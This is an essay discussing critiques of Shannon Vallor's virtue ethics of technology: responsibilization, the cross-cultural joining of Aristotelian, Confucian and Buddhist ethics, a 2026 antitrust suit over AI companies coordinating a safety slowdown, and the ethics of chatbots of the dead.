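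Van Bussel's more damaging charge is "neoliberal responsibilization", which means shifting ethical burdens onto individuals while leaving power structures alone. Van Bussel directs it at Vallor's governance reforms rather than her virtues. The charge fits transparency better than accountability. If a company only has to publish how it uses people's data, each customer has to read the notice and decide what to do about it. The burden falls on the company when a regulator can punish it for misusing the data.

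As evidence, van Bussel cites the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, arguing that its transparency rules have done little to curb Meta's surveillance of its users or OpenAI's data practices. Van Bussel gives no figures for this. Even if it is true, one law's failure to restrain powerful companies is a reason for stronger laws, and it doesn't show that an interest in character hinders them.

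The charge might be stronger against ethics training. A company could send its engineers on a course and then blame them when its product hurts someone. Vallor plainly doesn't want this, since she blames the incentives, but a company can still misuse her ideas. Nobody in this exchange has presented evidence on whether ethics courses help companies put off regulation. Van Bussel says only that two alternatives, antitrust action and worker ownership, "may be more effective".

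### An illustration: the slowdown lawsuit

A dispute from September 2026 is a useful test of these arguments, though it came after all the reviews. According to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on September 12 urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing development for safety. Leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued on behalf of subscribers across the United States. They allege that the leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors, which would reduce the value of a subscription.

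If all four leaders acted out of courage and concern for others, Amodei's essay would be a fair example of magnanimity, Vallor's virtue of moral leadership. Each leader could slow down his own company, and the plaintiffs say they would not object to that. But in July senior employees of several leading AI companies had signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. A company that slows down alone may lose its customers to less careful rivals, so a leader who cares about safety could reasonably conclude that slowing down alone would make matters worse. He needs some assurance that the others will slow down too, and the obvious way to get it is an agreement.

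The plaintiffs call this a "shortcut" and argue that companies may not "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". Vallor's 2022 remarks support the opposite view, because she thinks individual responsibility can't handle problems of this size. But the plaintiffs have a point that her theory doesn't address. To a subscriber, a slowdown that rivals arranged for safety could look exactly like one they arranged to save money. The public can't inspect the leaders' motives, so it makes sense to base legal judgments on the agreement instead.

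| Aim | What a virtuous executive can do alone | What needs law |
|---|---|---|
| Slow development | Slow her own company and accept the losses | A limit that also binds rivals who refuse |
| Coordinate on safety | Publish her own plans and invite others to follow | Clear permission for rivals to make joint plans |
| Win public trust | Let outsiders inspect her company | Inspections and penalties for every company |

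Amodei had anticipated the legal problem. In his essay, he asked the US government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the work did not need to wait for an exemption. Amodei did not think the government would have to take part in the talks, but there is a good case for having officials present. If they could stop any discussion of prices, well-meaning executives could cooperate without asking customers to trust their good character.

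Williams was right to expect resistance, but here it did not come only from people protecting their profits. President Donald Trump rejected the calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy". Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law, because they could collude and stifle competition. Van Bussel also worries about concentrated corporate power and recommends antitrust action, but in this case the plaintiffs are using antitrust law against a slowdown for safety. Breaking up the largest AI companies might reduce their political influence, but it would also create more rivals, all of whom would have to agree before any could safely slow down.

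A legislator drafting Amodei's waiver would have to weigh Hawley's fear of collusion against the danger of a race, with no existing rule for doing so. Vallor recommends practical wisdom for such decisions, and a legislator, unlike the engineer at the robot company, would have some power to act on it.

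## Can one framework join Aristotelian, Confucian and Buddhist ethics?

An agreement to slow down AI would also have to persuade officials in Beijing and Bangkok, whose ideas of wisdom may come from Confucius or the Buddha. Vallor thinks people from different traditions can deliberate together because Aristotelians, Confucians and Buddhists all teach the seven practices of moral self-cultivation she identifies. Some critics reply that she misreads the traditions, and others that nothing built from them could serve as a global ethic, even if she read them correctly. These objections need separate answers because an accurate reading of all three traditions might not persuade anyone, and Buddhists might gladly adopt the practices even if she misreads Buddhism.

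### Is the Buddhism only decoration?

McRae (2018), a scholar of Buddhism, writes in *Finding a place for buddhism in the ethics of the future* that she was excited to see Buddhist ideas in Vallor's book, since philosophers of virtue seldom look beyond Aristotle. But according to Vallor's summary of the objections, McRae asks whether the project needs those ideas, which might be superficial additions to an Aristotelian framework that they fit poorly.

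Vallor calls the Confucian and Buddhist traditions "entirely essential". English-speaking philosophers usually trace virtue ethics to ancient Greece, and she admits that her own early articles reinforced this impression. She compares a global ethic based only on Greek models to an architect's survey of world design that covered only columns, lintels and friezes. The other traditions also correct Aristotle's neglect of some subjects. Confucians pay far more attention than he does to family life, and Buddhists pay far more to suffering and vulnerability. Vallor calls Aristotle "damnably inattentive" to the latter two.

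This shows that Buddhism contributes something, since a regulator trained only on Aristotle might overlook the care-home resident who is frightened of the robot and can't say so. But a "corrective" to Aristotle still starts from Aristotle, so McRae is partly right. Vallor accepts that her European training limits her understanding of Buddhist thought.

McRae also objects that the book compares a single thinker, Aristotle, with Buddhism, a tradition spanning continents and millennia. Vallor answers that Aristotelianism includes more than Aristotle's own views. Modern Aristotelians have dropped his views on women and slavery, and her book draws on several of these later thinkers. She concedes that Buddhism is still far more diverse, but says her comparison depends only on the general idea that people can change themselves through practice. The Theravada and Mahayana schools of Buddhism pursue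 different aims, yet both teach self-cultivation. The comparison holds at this level of generality, which is also the level at which Huff found the framework too abstract.

The traditions also differ in how they use moral exemplars, the people or groups whose conduct or discipline others learn virtue from. McRae points out that Buddhism has no single model for learners at every stage, because what is morally best for someone depends on what she is psychologically capable of at the time. Vallor agrees, and suggests that this may be the better kind of exemplar. In one Buddhist story, the Buddha in a former life gives away his wife and children to wandering holy men. Nobody is supposed to copy him, but Vallor thinks such stories stretch people's sense of what generosity could be. She thinks laypeople can likewise learn from the discipline of monks and nuns without joining them. Admiring a whistleblower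 who lost everything might similarly give an engineer the courage to raise a safety problem in a meeting.

Buddhists also deny that anyone has a substantial, lasting self (the doctrine of *anātman*), which seems to leave nothing for a character to belong to. Vallor anticipated this objection in her book and answered it successfully. Buddhists accept that people appear to have fairly stable personalities during their lives, with memories and habits. An engineer who practises honesty can become more honest in this everyday sense, which is all Vallor's ethics needs.

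Vallor has more trouble answering McRae's charge that she confuses spiritual liberation with self-cultivation. She says the two are distinct but compatible, since a person can improve her character in ways that make her less attached to it. This is true, but an Aristotelian practises because good character is a large part of living well, whereas a Buddhist is also trying to become free of attachment. They may recommend the same practice for years and then disagree about a new technology that encourages attachment.

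McRae suggested that Vallor use *bodhicitta*, the Mahayana resolve to awaken for the sake of all beings, as a basis for care, attention, empathy and perspective. Vallor welcomed the advice. Her book already describes exercises in seeing the world as another being does, and she wants new versions that teach people to attend to things humans did not evolve to watch over, such as the climate and the oceans. A company planning a data centre could use such an exercise to consider the people who share its water supply. Anyone could do this without hoping to awaken, so the exercise is useful worldwide, but leaving out that hope also makes it much less Buddhist.

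### What Vallor rejects in Aristotle

Aristotle describes each virtue as a mean between two extremes, as courage lies between cowardice and rashness. Curzer, again as Vallor reports him, argues that neither the Confucian mean nor the Buddhist Middle Way is the same idea. Vallor agrees, but replies that Aristotle's own doctrine is untidy, because nobody can be too just or too wise, and some virtues lie much closer to one extreme than the other. She treats the mean as a rule of thumb, and claims only that virtue traditions generally value balance and "appropriate measure".

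Vallor calls this kind of likeness a conceptual resonance, meaning that the ideas are close enough for discussion but not equivalent. She says nearly all direct comparisons between the virtues of different cultures break down somewhere, but people can still learn from them, just as speakers of different native languages manage to communicate. This is a good defence of discussion between traditions, but it is less useful for reaching decisions, because two people can understand each other perfectly and still disagree. Balance is also such a broad idea that even a utilitarian who weighs harms against benefits is looking for a kind of balance.

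Curzer's other objection affects the framework more directly. He finds no notion in Aristotle of extending moral concern to more people, one of the seven practices. Vallor had already called this practice's role in Aristotle "obscure" and tried to reconstruct it from his account of the best kind of friendship. She replies that if her reconstruction fails, "so much the worse for Aristotle". She never promised to keep everything in the classical traditions, and she thinks each contains commitments that are "simply wrong".

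This is a reasonable answer for someone building a new ethic, but it weakens the claim that all three traditions share the seven practices. If Curzer is right, only two of the traditions teach this practice. It is also the most important practice for a global ethic of AI, since the people an AI system harms may live far from the people who built it.

Vallor has since criticised Aristotle further. In 2022 she told the Carnegie Council that he wanted to deny citizenship to people skilled in crafts because he considered it demeaning to provide necessary services to others. She blamed this bias on the privileged men who wrote most ethical theory, and credited feminist philosophers of the 1970s and 1980s with restoring care to ethics. In her own account of care as a virtue, she values the service that Aristotle looked down on. According to van Bussel's summary, *The AI Mirror* traces a similar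 prejudice to Plato, who excluded craftsmen from political deliberation.

She is surely right about service, but anyone who keeps some parts of a tradition and discards others needs a standard for choosing. Vallor's standard is practical. She asks what will help people flourish together on this planet. As she said in the same interview, eight billion people can't live like ancient Greeks or sixth-century Confucians. A review of *The AI Mirror* in Comment finds this insufficient, because Vallor never settles what human beings are or what their lives are for. She follows the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who thought humans make themselves, but a few pages later she approvingly cites Alasdair MacIntyre, who stressed how much people depend on one another. The reviewer thinks a full account would have to be religious.

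Vallor could answer that people make themselves with other people's help, and she needn't accept the reviewer's theology. But she says that every virtue tradition has a conception of the highest good and of what human beings are like, so by her own account a new one would need these too. A school might have to choose between an AI tutor that lets pupils work alone and one that sends them to ask a classmate. Ortega's view seems to favour the first and MacIntyre's the second.

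### A Confucian complaint about ritual

In *Why Confucianism Matters in Ethics of Technology*, a chapter in a handbook Vallor edited, the Confucian philosopher Pak-Hang Wong lists her book among works that bring Confucian values to technology but neglect ritual, or *li*. *Li* covers funerals and sacrifices, but also everyday conduct such as how to greet a guest. Wong argues that a discussion of Confucian ethics is incomplete without it, because ritual shapes how people do things as well as what they do.

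His best example comes from the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius. Confucius complains that people call a son dutiful merely for feeding his parents, when people feed their dogs and horses too. A care robot that serves lunch on time would also fail this test, but the son who bought it might pass if he still came to eat with his mother and served her first.

Vallor discusses ritual, and in her reply to Curzer she used it as a model of habits that stay flexible, but Wong objects that she gives it too little room. He also borrows an argument from the philosopher Joel Kupperman, who thought Aristotelians treat ethical decisions as a game for one person, although good conduct depends on how others receive it. Vallor's practice of relational understanding partly meets this argument. But ritual is probably the hardest part of Confucian ethics to share across cultures. Wong cites a description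 of *li* as a "cultural grammar", and a respectful gesture may mean nothing to someone who has never learned that grammar.

Confucian philosophers have developed their own ethics of technology. Wang and Wong, in *Epilogue*, report that all the contributors to a volume on the subject share a Confucian understanding of the person that differs from those of other traditions. They propose harmonious technology as the goal. Vallor has no reason to object, since she expects traditions to keep their own ideas of the good life. But if each tradition develops its own ethics of AI, people will still need a way to make decisions together.

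### From shared practices to a global ethic

Huff doubts that the world will agree on the virtues in the foreseeable future. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he points out that movements as different as the Muslim *ummah* and Marxist internationalism have long tried to unite people around shared principles, without success. A standard of virtue needs exemplars whom everyone recognises, in a community whose members trust one another. Industrialisation has been breaking up such communities for over a century. The exemplars of Vallor's three traditions would also find plenty to criticise in each other. A global ethic might even cause conflict. Huff saw evidence of this in the elections around the time of the book's publication, in which nationalists often defeated globalists.

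He suggests two more modest goals. One is a shared ethic within a global subculture. AI researchers might be one such subculture, since they read the same papers and move between the same companies. The other is a shared vocabulary for discussing virtue, which each culture could use to renew its own practices. This is close to Vallor's 2022 view that cultures share an "under-layer" of practices but no single ethical framework. For example, a Buddhist and a Confucian can both practise self-examination without agreeing about the good life.

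Jeffrey Bilbro, a professor of English who reviewed the book in 2018, thinks even shared practices need a smaller setting. He argues that people learn virtue from those they live with and that a global digital community can't replace them. He quotes Vallor defending the possibility of global cultivation of virtue by listing the alternatives: giving up hope, trusting to luck and praying for salvation. Bilbro replies that disliking the alternatives doesn't make a global community of virtuous technology users possible, which is a fair criticism of that passage.

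Bilbro's positive examples are the Amish and the Bruderhof, religious communities whose members decide together which technologies to accept. They can do so because they share an idea of what their life is for. But a village that refuses AI can't stop a distant company from using it in ways that affect the village. When a reader raised a similar worry about problems such as climate change, Bilbro answered that people should form virtues on a small scale and then exercise them on larger ones, though he admitted that this was incomplete. Vallor could accept most of this answer, since people might learn honesty at home and need it at an international negotiation.

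Don Howard asked why the book used only these three traditions. Vallor answered that no single book could cover every tradition, and that she wanted a "proof of concept" that virtue ethics could resonate across cultures. She named Islamic, Hindu, Jewish, Native American and African traditions among the others she might have discussed. She also said that her chosen three resonate especially strongly on self-cultivation, and that some other traditions would be harder to fit. Her proof of concept therefore rests on favourable cases, and a tradition centred on obedience to divine law would have been a harder test.

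Howard also wanted people to build new common ground, beyond conversation between existing communities. Vallor said this was her aim. She hopes for a "global public character", a set of norms and skills for decisions that affect much of humanity. It would leave local ideas of the good life more or less intact. Her model is the Federation in *Star Trek*, whose members share civic virtues but keep their own cultures. But local ways of life must not prevent their members from taking part in global civic life. Somebody would have to decide when a tradition had broken this rule, and its members might well reject the decision.

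Van Bussel objects that Vallor's virtues run into the "incommensurability of traditions", the lack of a common standard for comparing or ranking them, and gives Confucian ethics, Aristotelian ethics and the African tradition of Ubuntu as examples. Van Bussel gives the point only two sentences and supports it with an encyclopedia entry about scientific theories. Vallor had already described the world's cultures as "morally incommensurable" in her 2016 book, in a passage that Bilbro quotes. She considers this a reason why people need new ways to cooperate.

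People also criticise traditions without appealing to a neutral standard. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) describes research that reinterprets Ubuntu through feminism and uses it to criticise both Western individualism and patriarchal forms of community. The researchers point to mines and electronic waste sites in the AI supply chain that displace women farmers, and call for accountability and repair. Vallor has never made Ubuntu part of her framework, but she also wants technology to serve care and restoration. This is the kind of conceptual resonance she hoped for, and van Bussel's argument gives no reason to think it impossible.

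### A test: chatbots of the dead

A case makes it easier to judge whether such resonances can settle a dispute. Suppose two brothers lose their mother, and a company offers to build a chatbot from her messages that would talk like her. One brother keeps Confucian rites and the other is a Buddhist. Both practise all seven of Vallor's habits, and each listens carefully to the other.

The first brother could find support in Wang Zhenhui's *From Personator Sacrifice to Digital Sacrifice* (January 2026). Wang argues that a "deadbot" can help the living express grief and reverence if it becomes part of mourning and sacrificial rites. The bot would play the part of the dead person and give the spirit something to inhabit. Wang points out that mourners have changed these rites before, first replacing a living impersonator of the dead with a tablet, and later replacing the tablet with a portrait.

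The second brother might turn to *It is becoming easier to create AI avatars of the deceased*, in which the Buddhist scholar Elaine Lai questions whether digital afterlives ease suffering or deepen people's attachment to illusion. In the version published by Religion News Service, Lai explains that many Buddhists believe a dead person's consciousness takes 49 days to pass into its next life. During that time, the family recites prayers and practises generosity on the dead person's behalf. A son who keeps talking to a copy of his mother may be avoiding the impermanence that these rites help him face.

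Wang warns that depending on a deadbot upsets the balance between expressing grief fully and restraining it, and that treating the bot as a replacement disrespects the dead. For these reasons, neither brother wants to chat with it every evening. But they disagree about using it in the yearly sacrifice, and more practice won't resolve this. Relational understanding leads each son to consider what he owes his mother. One concludes that he owes her continuing reverence, and the other that he should help her move on. Prudential judgment helps people choose means to a good end, but the brothers disagree about the end.

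Neither brother represents his whole tradition. In *Re-animating the ancestors*, Sparrow says Confucians would have to ask how far the technology automates the work of remembering and whether it corrodes respect for parents. Sparrow adds that Daoists might object because they disagree with Confucians about the place of ritual in a good life. In *Conversation from Beyond the Grave?*, Elder (2019) uses a debate about funerals and mourning in classical Chinese philosophy to assess the same technology. So the shared practices don't guarantee agreement, even among people who have the same texts.

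Vallor's pluralism suggests letting each family decide, which works well for private mourning. In Science News' *Should we use AI to resurrect digital 'ghosts' of the dead?*, Nowaczyk-Basińska says that no universal ethical framework for AI simulations of the dead is possible because attitudes to death differ so much between cultures. Nowaczyk-Basińska also worries about product placement, such as a bot recommending a delivery service when someone asks for a family recipe. People who mourn differently could still agree to ban such advertising, so a law could forbid it everywhere and leave the rites to families.

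This division fails when people with different beliefs must make one decision together. *What might Confucius say?* (Jecker, Nie and Ho, 2026) considers digital doubles of patients who are newly dead, dying or comatose. Suppose the mother is still alive but in a coma, and her doctors want to consult her double about whether to continue treatment. If one son accepts its answers as evidence of her wishes and the other regards them as an illusion, the hospital can't follow both. Vallor's virtue of civility would help the brothers listen to each other, but the hospital would still need a rule about whose consent counts.
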